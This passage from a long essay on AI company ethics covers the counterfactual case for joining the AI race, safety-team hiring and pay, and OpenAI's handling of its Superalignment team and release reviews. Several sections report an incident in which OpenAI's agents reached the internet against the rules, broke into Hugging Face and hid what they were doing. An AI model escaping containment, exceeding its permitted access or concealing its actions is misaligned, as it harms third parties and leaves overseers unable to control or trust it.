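Glover separately considers the case in which someone else would do exactly the same thing. He doesn't think avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing is worth much for its own sake, so he gives little weight to a refusal that changes nothing. But refusals usually have side effects, and one is that other people may refuse too. Wiener was counting on this when he published his letter about the guided missiles.

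Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is more critical of people who say that others would have done it. In one example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman was essential, but both are responsible, as with the ten people who push a car off a cliff. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm alone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can each say that the others would carry on. If that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for a danger they had created together.

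This answers the defence that taking part "makes no difference", but Anthropic's founders claim that by taking part they can reduce the danger. A man who joins the gunmen to spoil their aim is doing something quite different from shooting. But he has to be right that he can spoil it, and because he carries a loaded gun himself, he could add to the harm. The founders' defence therefore still depends on whether s is larger than a.

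### Taking care once inside the race

Suppose that s is larger than a, and that a founder was right to enter. The founder still has to be careful afterwards, because that care is most of what s consists of. Similarly, a mediocre surgeon may have a good reason to operate if the patient's only other option is a worse surgeon, but they still have to wash their hands.

The defence is harder to apply when being careful means delaying a model. In a revised policy, quoted from Axios in *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, Anthropic promised to delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This applies the counterfactual defence to each model as well as to the company's existence. This has some logic, since a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence. But the promise lapses when a rival is close, which is when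 companies are most tempted to rush. If every company adopted the same policy, neither of two evenly matched companies would have to delay a dangerous model.

A company can take many precautions whether or not it is ahead of its rivals. OpenAI could have left its monitors on during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without losing its lead. Founders who use the counterfactual defence should at least be able to say which precautions they will keep whatever their rivals do. Otherwise they are asking for credit for a benefit they haven't committed to providing.

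### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer had anything to gain from promoting the company.

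Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) also quotes his answer to them, that racing to make superintelligence safe "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This standard is much higher than s being slightly larger than a, and it resembles Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake.

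Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, and stayed at Anthropic. He believes the company "is trying its best", although "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, but he worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems build their own, more capable successors. Someone who holds these views can reasonably stay, because there is still time to work on the problem and Anthropic has the models to work on. But the lack of a plan is also a reason to stop building, and having a safety researcher on staff doesn't stop anything unless managers act on what the researcher finds.

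The two men also did different jobs. Coxon trained new models, so by leaving he stopped adding to a. Hubinger works on safety, so s might fall if he left. Coxon's departure probably didn't slow Anthropic much, since it can hire someone else to do pretraining. The publicity may well have mattered more. His post had drawn over 115 million views by the next day. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," and AI workers used the moment to press their executives for a pause.

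### Bengio's call to leave

A month later, on 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects outright each company's claim that only it will deploy the technology morally.

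Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it lacks time and "people like you". He therefore has an interest in the answer, though a smaller and more openly declared one than a founder has. LawZero also makes his proposal more practical, because it gives safety researchers somewhere to go. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

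Some critics had gone further years earlier, in online arguments over whether a careers service should advertise jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argued that safety research inside these companies could do net harm, because the companies could use it to avoid stricter rules or to attract idealistic engineers who end up making the models more powerful. This is safety-washing, or using safety language or hires to look responsible without changing any decisions. The critics also feared that the research would never catch up with the models and that the jobs would become ceremonial. Coxon's career fits part of this worry, since he joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety and spent his time there training models.

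People who disagreed with the critics replied that even a ceremonial job can be useful. Engineers who have lunch every day with someone who is worried may take the danger more seriously than engineers who only talk to one another. Safety staff can keep track of what a company is doing and put their warnings in writing, and they will already be in place if its politics change. Employees can also expose recklessness that outsiders would never hear about. The critics responded to this last point by asking when insiders would blow the whistle if none had done so yet. This objection has been somewhat weaker since September 2026, when several employees spoke publicly, but most of them warned about the industry's direction rather than revealing hidden misconduct.

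In another of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Parfit thinks you should obviously save the ten, even though a quarter share in saving a hundred sounds better. A safety researcher is in that position if Anthropic could easily replace them with someone equally good and an understaffed non-profit needs them. The case for staying is stronger if the replacement would be worse or less willing to object.

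Benton describes the dilemma much as founders do. His former colleagues fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He chose to join METR, where he can check the companies from outside. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped launch the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, urges people who remain to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". That seems the right question. An employee who can't name a decision they have changed or could change has a weak case for staying on safety grounds. Many of Coxon's colleagues don't seem to have been using such leverage. He told Time that they were resigned to the race and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

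Employees need to discount their own reasoning for the same reasons founders do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, which he thought was unusually important and suited his skills. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) discusses the case for and against safety-minded people working at companies like Anthropic. He planned to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader reasonably asked why he would take equity at all, when his own work might show that further training was unsafe. Declining equity, or promising to give it away, would be an easy way to make one's reasons for staying more credible.

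### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

So far "risk" has meant the risk of a catastrophe for human beings, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suspects that some people inside AI companies judge risk differently. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that many of them are drawn to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems turn out to be sentient, and can be happier and far more numerous than people, that view could favour handing them nearly everything. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians at these companies would endorse human extinction, but he fears they might accept a risk of it. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in charge of society, a utilitarian who thought this a terrible waste of future happiness might be tempted to release AI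 systems capable of taking over.

*The standard case for delaying AI* is an example of the reasoning that worries Hendrycks. It argues that the usual case for delay rests on ethical assumptions that aren't strictly utilitarian, although one could rescue the case by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering. By that reasoning, a founder's careless rival might not look so bad. But Hendrycks has little evidence about how common such views are among decision-makers. He relies partly on the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and on personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the effective altruism movement. Such ties are poor evidence that someone would risk humanity's survival.

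In the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one reader replies that a utilitarian can consistently want humans to survive and stay in control, because they may doubt that AI systems can feel anything or fear that the systems' lives would be miserable. Another points out that an AI with arbitrary goals won't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who would welcome happy AI successors has to solve alignment first. The thread also contains a complaint that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too.

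These replies answer the charge that utilitarians must want humanity replaced, but a narrower worry remains about founders of any moral outlook. Whoever estimates s and a also decides what counts as a loss, and the public can't check that decision if the company doesn't disclose it. Founders who rely on the counterfactual defence could at least publish their estimates and say whether they would count a future without people as a failure.

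## Recruiting people to develop safeguards

A founder who claims to be more careful than rivals needs safety staff, employees whose main job is to develop, test or enforce safeguards. They build the sandbox, read the monitor's alerts and try to make the model misbehave before a customer does. Founders can start recruiting them on the company's first day, but can do it badly, for instance by hiring a well-known researcher before deciding what that person will do.

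### Deciding which risks need an owner

A sensible first step is to list the ways the product could hurt someone and assign each to one employee, who has to notice the problem and answer for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work by stage. During research, OpenAI tries to contain models in sandboxes. Once its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. It treats incident response as a separate job.

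Going through the stages can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a list of topics. The Hugging Face break-in involved hacking, so a list of topics would have assigned it to the cybersecurity expert. But it happened during research, and the people who dealt with the July outage didn't understand the agents' messages. If one person had been responsible for agents behaving oddly during tests, it would have been their job to find out what the messages meant.

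The firm that ranks job applicants needs a much shorter list of risks. Its software might score people unfairly or leak their applications, an employer might reject people on the score alone, or the model's supplier might change it without warning. One engineer can be responsible for several of these risks, but assigning a risk to "the team" leaves no one really responsible for it.

### Defining the jobs

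Most safety work falls into five jobs, which need quite different people.

| Job | What the person does | Useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Develops training methods that make a model pursue its developers' goals, and checks whether they worked | Machine-learning research |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measures whether a model can break into networks, say, or help someone make a pathogen | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |
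| Misuse monitoring | Finds customers who use the product for fraud, weapons or abuse, and cuts them off | Fraud investigation, intelligence work |
| Security | Stops outsiders from stealing the model, and stops the model from leaving its test environment | Corporate or government cybersecurity |
| Incident response | Halts the system, finds the cause and tells the people affected | Aviation, nuclear power, emergency planning |

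Job advertisements can be very specific. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent particular kinds of misuse, including an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Anthropic said it names the exact harm to reach the right candidates. Konrad's *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (2026) reported that the company had advertised in January for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, with a doctorate in chemistry or a similar field. An advertisement for a "safety researcher" would mostly attract machine-learning people, few of whom could tell whether a model's recipe for an explosive would work.

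A start-up that can't retrain its supplier's model has little use for an alignment researcher. It mostly needs people who can test and monitor the system and respond when something goes wrong.

### Where the candidates come from

Machine-learning researchers understand how models work and can build new safeguards themselves, but they are expensive to hire, and many of the best already work for a rival. An analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to move to Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Safety leaders also change companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to another start-up six months later, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A founder who hires a rival's safety researcher may make the rival less safe by about as much as they make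 their own company safer, though the rival loses less if it was ignoring that researcher.

Safety fellowships do more to increase the number of people in the field. A fellowship typically pays a newcomer to do a research project for several months under an experienced supervisor. A company that hosts fellows sees months of their work before it offers anyone a job, which is far more informative than an afternoon of interviews.

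People who complete a fellowship may then struggle to find a junior job in AI safety. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* looked at 69 openings at AI safety organisations, of which only 11 stated a minimum number of years' experience. The median minimum was four years, and hardly any of the 11 asked for two years or less. This is thin evidence, but Anthropic's own figures show a similar pattern. Junior people fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, according to People Matters' *Anthropic's junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*. Anthropic hired more technical staff overall, but its technical hiring would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires steady. The field could run short of experienced safety staff if every company waits for another to train them.

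Aviation and nuclear power have decades of practice at preventing rare disasters. Their engineers learn to report near misses, consider how several small faults could combine, and keep a system switched off until they know why it failed. Someone with that training would probably have objected when OpenAI resumed its tests after the July outage. But aircraft engineers can often estimate how frequently a part will fail, while nobody can reliably estimate how frequently a language model will. People from these industries are also used to having a regulator's support. They seem best suited to incident response and to running hazardous tests, alongside a colleague who understands the models.

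### Testing skills and screening for values

Skills are easier to test. A company can give an applicant for a testing job a model with a hidden fault and a day to find it. Axios reports that Anthropic wants safety analysts who can think like someone trying to evade detection. Anthropic could show candidates records from a hundred accounts, three of them fraudulent, and ask which ones they would investigate.

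Companies also have reason to screen everyone else for values, since an engineer who doesn't care about safeguards can undo a specialist's work. This may matter more as AI takes over routine tasks. Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly assess applicants on "judgment and commitment" instead of skills that AI has automated, according to a company report described in People Matters. "Commitment" could mean working hard or believing in the company's mission, and an employer that confuses the two may hire hard-working people who never question the mission.

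An interviewer can find out whether candidates have thought about who might get hurt and can explain a risk clearly. Sincerity is much harder to judge, especially in candidates who have rehearsed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 51% of coaching requests at Interviewing.io, which prepares people for job interviews. Much of that coaching is presumably technical, but someone who pays to practise coding questions has probably also prepared an answer about why safety matters to them.

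Past sacrifices are better evidence of a candidate's commitment to safety than good interview answers. Examples include delaying a launch, reporting a fault that a manager wanted to ignore, or leaving a job over a matter of principle. But relying on this evidence favours people who were secure enough to take the risk, and a 23-year-old may never have had the chance.

A lot of the selection happens before the interview. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a description of its culture that began with truth-seeking. Apollo says several applicants told interviewers that the description had prompted them to apply. They had a reason to flatter their interviewers, but a clear statement of values plausibly attracts people who share them and puts off some who don't.

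This kind of selection could also leave a company with employees who are very worried about AI but nearly all accept the counterfactual defence. Someone who thinks Anthropic's existence makes the world more dangerous is unlikely to apply there, and an interview about the mission may screen out the few who do. The remaining employees would be good at spotting a weak safeguard but much worse at asking whether the company should build the model at all. Coxon's description of his colleagues at Anthropic sounds a lot like this group.

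On the other hand, Anthropic hired Coxon, Benton and Hubinger, who all later said alarming things in public, so its hiring process can't be removing all dissent. Companies can also lose critics after hiring them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 without a good explanation, according to the newsletter *AI #190*. The firings may have had nothing to do with the researchers' views, but colleagues who don't know the reason may become more cautious about speaking up.

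To reduce the danger, interviewers can assess a candidate's concern about harm separately from their agreement with the company's strategy. They might ask each candidate for the best case against releasing the company's latest product, and grade the quality of the argument whatever the candidate believes. They could also describe a test in which the system goes down, agents exchange strange messages, and a manager wants everything running again by four o'clock. Interviewers learn more from a candidate who asks what the messages mean than from one who says that safety is a core value.

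### What the jobs pay

Anthropic's misuse specialists earn in the middle to upper $200,000s a year, according to Axios, and OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) gives the top of the pay range for some other jobs: $325,000 for a safety data scientist at OpenAI, $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst whose work includes child protection, and $239,000 plus shares and a bonus for a child-safety strategist at Google.

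Safety staff should earn roughly as much as the engineers building the product, or the best of them will move to product work. But if much of their pay is in shares, they may lose money by recommending a delay, a conflict Carlsmith acknowledged when he joined Anthropic. A founder can offer them more salary and less equity.

High pay also has drawbacks for everyone else. Axios concludes that talent is flocking to companies instead of government, which leaves fewer experts to check the companies from outside. Small start-ups can't match these salaries either.

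### Counting the safety staff

Frontier developers don't publish how many safety staff they employ. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give a Bloomberg columnist any numbers, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. In March 2026, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%), according to the column as published in Mint.

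Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, so it will have missed people who don't describe their work online. It may also have overcounted, because it included participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

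OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. It probably does, since by July the company had told Axios that it had hundreds of people dedicated to safety. But even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff at all four companies, the true share would be about 10%.

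A small share of staff may be enough for some safety work. According to the column, a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Alignment research might also need only a small team, given the right people and enough computing power. Misuse monitoring needs more staff as a company gains customers, because the number of suspicious accounts grows too.

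Anthropic and OpenAI have been advertising more jobs in sales than in research. For the Epoch AI study *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles that leading developers advertised in early March. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both companies. Over a year, their share of openings had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

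Denain and Hutcheson warn that job advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there, and that one advertisement may produce ten hires or none. They don't report safety jobs as a separate category. A company could recruit hundreds of salespeople without weakening its safeguards if it also hired enough people to monitor what the new customers do.

Later counts are less careful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* (2026) described a July study of about 1,080 openings, roughly 670 of them at OpenAI, but gave no breakdown by type of job. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, counted 195 sales roles and 58 in "trust and safety" at OpenAI in May. It put sales at 29% of the total, close to Epoch AI's figure, so trust and safety would be about 9%. That is well above Glass.ai's 3.4%, but the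 categories probably don't match, so the difference may not mean that safety teams are growing faster than the rest of the company.

LinkedIn reported in October that AI safety vacancies across the wider job market had risen by 91% in a year, while vacancies for specialists who install AI in customers' businesses had risen by 226%. Neither percentage means much without the starting numbers, which InternetUA's report doesn't give. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements, so someone could count the safety jobs in the same way each month to track how safety recruitment at those two companies changes.

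### A safety team, or everyone's job

Anthropic also told the columnist that safety was "not siloed into one function". A good argument for this is that specialists in a separate department may hear about a model only when it is nearly finished, while the engineers who train it can prevent faults that specialists would have to find later.

The drawback is that knowledge of AI ethics varies by job. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them involved in AI development. Managers and the analysts who set a product's requirements were generally more familiar with ethical principles for AI than software testers were. Security and privacy staff knew about data protection but concentrated on traditional measures such as encryption. People at mid-sized companies and in government described stronger ethical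 procedures than people at smaller firms did.

The respondents rated their own knowledge in 2024, and many came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they may not resemble the staff of a frontier developer. But Baldwin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI practitioners were unsure who was responsible for moral failures and passed the responsibility to users or senior managers. Telling everybody that safety is their job won't fix that, and may worsen the problem of many hands.

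A company can avoid this by giving people outside the safety team specific tasks. The firm that ranks applicants could require any engineer who changes the scoring to run the test with paired applications first. One person would still be responsible for keeping the test up to date and noticing when colleagues skipped it.

OpenAI has been moving towards integration. Early in 2026 it broke up a seven-person team that promoted its mission of benefiting humanity and moved the members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July its head of safety was leaving, and it planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. An executive with both jobs can fix a safety problem without negotiating with another department, but is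 also under pressure to deliver research.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI formed its preparedness team in 2023 to study severe risks from its models. It moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning the following year, and other researchers on the team left soon afterwards. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. He warned that it would be "a stressful job" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*).

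According to Ratnam (2025), in *OpenAI is Hiring a New Head of Preparedness to Tackle AI Risks*, the new head would run the company's system for tracking dangerous capabilities and make sure that no model was released without proper safeguards. The job covered cybersecurity, biological misuse and AI systems that improve themselves, and Altman also mentioned users' mental health. Few candidates could be expert in all of these areas, so OpenAI was in effect looking for someone to coordinate experts.

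OpenAI filled the post in less than six weeks. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). He called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" and said that he would sleep better that night. Scandinaro had spent about nine months at Anthropic. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for more than two and a half years, working on artificial training data, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. This was a fairly short record in safety for such a senior post, though a product manager's experience of getting different teams to cooperate would have been useful.

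Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior people in other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company still had the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The spokesperson didn't mention Scandinaro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that no one disputes the division of work by subject.

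Whether or not the team still exists, dividing the work by subject has the advantage of letting biologists judge biological risks. Constantin worried that no single team would see all the risks together. That would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hacking, faulty containment and agents that hid what they were doing. The arrangement could work well if Jain has the time and information to connect such problems. She has had to do this while colleagues were leaving. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the ethics chief, the chief futurist and another safety leader among recent departures.

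The case shows that a salary is weak evidence of a company's commitment. OpenAI paid generously, hired quickly and praised its choice in public, but within seven months outsiders couldn't tell whether the team its hire had joined still existed. Keeping such a post stable is harder than advertising it, and so is the separate problem of giving its holder a real say in decisions.

### When the whole company is ten people

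If 3.4% of its staff worked on safety, a firm of 36 people would have 1.2 safety employees. A firm of ten would have about a third of a full-time position, which in practice means no one. A firm would need about 30 people to have one full-time safety employee.

Ten people working five days a week work 50 days in total, and 3.4% of that is 1.7 days. The founder of a ten-person firm could therefore match the frontier developers' share by spending about that much time on safety each week. For the founder of the five-person firm that ranks applicants, it would take most of one day.

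The developers' share is a benchmark, but a poor guide to what a particular product needs. A firm whose software affects thousands of people's job prospects may need much more than 3.4%, while one whose software sorts holiday photographs may need less.

The founder can also pay outside specialists, as even OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that researchers from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, have been assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company since November 2026, under rules on conflicts of interest and on what they may publish. The applicant-ranking firm could pay a statistician to design its paired test, an employment lawyer to review the results and a security specialist to try to steal the applications, each for a few days' work.

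However, contractors may be reluctant to criticize the firm that pays them, and they will be gone when an applicant complains six weeks later or the supplier changes its model. Someone inside the firm has to remain responsible for the safeguards. In a firm of ten, that should usually be the founder, who can refuse to ship the product without anyone's approval.

Well-documented start-ups whose first employee was an ethics or safety lead are hard to find. The nearest example is probably Anthropic, whose founders included OpenAI's former head of safety and policy. It had around 40 people in April 2022 and didn't release Claude until March 2023, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. By then it had raised more than $700 million, so it could hire researchers for nearly two years before it had much to sell, which very few founders can do. Even at Anthropic, the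 early emphasis on research didn't last, as sales had become the largest category of its job openings by 2026.

### Safety staff as advertising

Critics can reasonably suspect that some of this hiring is safety-washing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advertised for staff to explain its safety work to the public, including a "strategic narrative and impact lead", according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. Anthropic and Cohere had advertised similar jobs. These employees don't make a model any safer, and nobody should count them as safety staff. Honest explanation is still valuable, and one of OpenAI's advertisements asked for someone who would explain "the uncertainties that remain".

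Real safety work can also be good for sales. An analyst quoted by Tang thought that Anthropic's guardrails had helped it win business customers. A commercial benefit alone doesn't make the work safety-washing. A car maker may fit better brakes purely to sell more cars, and the brakes still work. The charge is fair when a company hires safety staff and then carries on as before. Developers could answer it by publishing how many people they have in each safety job and how many left during the year. They have chosen not to, so they have little reason to object when a columnist counts LinkedIn profiles instead.

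### Safety research that makes models better

Some safety research also makes products more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which set off much of the present AI race. A founder who hires such researchers to reduce risk may also speed up the race.

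This objection applies more strongly to some alignment research than to most other safety jobs. Closing a fraudster's account or repairing a sandbox doesn't make the next model more powerful. Capability testing falls in between, since a good test of hacking skill also gives developers a score to improve. A frontier developer that takes the objection seriously can put more of its money into monitoring, security and incident response. It can also ask alignment researchers to explain beforehand how their work might be used to build a stronger model, and whether the safety benefit would be worth it.

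The firm that ranks job applicants needn't worry much about this. If its tests show that the software marks down good candidates because of a foreign degree, fixing that makes the product both fairer and better at ranking applicants.

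## Giving safety staff a say in decisions

Safety staff mostly find problems, such as a model that lies in tests or a filter that misses one dangerous request in fifty, and somebody else decides whether to launch. In May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees noticed its agents reaching the internet against the rules. A larger team might have noticed sooner, but that wouldn't have helped unless someone with the power to stop the tests had listened.

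A company can give safety staff influence through a good reporting line, a guaranteed budget, a right to block releases, access to the board, and protection when they object. Executives can get round all of these, though getting round some of them takes more effort and leaves more evidence.

### Who the safety lead reports to

The safety lead's manager hears bad news first and decides the lead's pay and promotion. If that manager is the head of product, the person who hears that a launch is unsafe is also the person who promised the launch date. Having the lead report to the chief executive avoids this conflict, unless the chief executive has also promised the date.

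A reporting line is easy to set up and almost as easy to undo, since a chief executive can redraw the organisation chart in an afternoon. OpenAI has dissolved at least three teams with a safety or public-interest mission since 2024. It disbanded its Superalignment team in May of that year. Miles Brundage, whose team worked on policies for the company and for society at large, left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He had been there for over six years, and OpenAI disbanded his "AGI readiness" team as he left, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person.) OpenAI then disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026. Each change may have had a good reason, but anyone who now leads a safety team at OpenAI knows that the company could dissolve that team too.

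### Superalignment and the 20% promise

Alignment researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. If they must ask for it each time, they compete with product teams that can justify their requests with revenue. A guaranteed share is supposed to end that competition.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything close to that. It received an ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked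 for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

The promise was also vague enough to be hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023. The team might have expected to use 200 chips for four years. But OpenAI could also have spread the 20% across the period by supplying 5%, or 50 chips, each year. Or it could have supplied 10 chips for each of the first three years and 170 in the fourth. Because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the company's total would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips by 2027, the team would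 have had 2% of them even under the most generous reading.

Sutskever, who also sat on the board, was the team's advocate for a while. In November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman was soon back in charge, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse because nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start, but in either case a guarantee is weak if it depends on one well-connected person.

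Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was breaking up the team and reassigning them. In ten months, the team had published at least one substantial result, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

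Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, suggests that these and other departures happened either because OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously or because the people who left were deluded. He points out that Sutskever and Leike weren't clinging to an obsolete department, since they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. That is convincing, but a third, more mundane possibility is that OpenAI's leaders still feared the danger but preferred a different kind of research. They also had little reason to favour a team whose leader had tried to remove Altman. Salib accepts that people could honestly disagree, but still thinks it was irresponsible to disband the team so soon. That seems right, since nobody had solved the problem the team was set up to solve.

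A firmer promise would have named a number of chips and a time period, let the team see the accounts, and given someone outside the research department the job of settling disputes. For a start-up, the equivalent is a promise of staff time. If an engineer at the firm that ranks job applicants is supposed to spend Fridays testing for unfairness, the founder has to refuse a customer who wants a new feature by Friday.

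### The right to block a release

A blocking right means a launch can't go ahead until a named person or group approves it. This is stronger than a budget, but also more tempting to bypass, because the company can't make money from the model until the safety staff agree.

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati, the company's former CTO, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, as Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports.

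Murati isn't a neutral witness, because she now runs a rival company and had helped to refuse chips to the Superalignment team. But she was speaking under threat of perjury, and her account has some support. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It reports that directors had already discovered a breach of the safety board's rules, though this may have been a different episode. If Murati is right, one executive could waive the review by telling another that the lawyers didn't mind. That would have been much harder if the reviewers had been required to confirm any exemption in writing.

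OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove this power. The institute also found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

A company can reasonably keep the power to override its safety reviewers, since they can be wrong too and may argue less carefully if they can never be overruled. But it could make that power harder to use by requiring the chief executive to write down the reasons, send them to the board with the reviewers' advice, and wait a week before launching. In a five-person firm, the engineer who runs the fairness test could similarly hold back an update until it passes, and the founder could overrule the engineer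 only in a signed note that customers may ask to see.

### Access to the board

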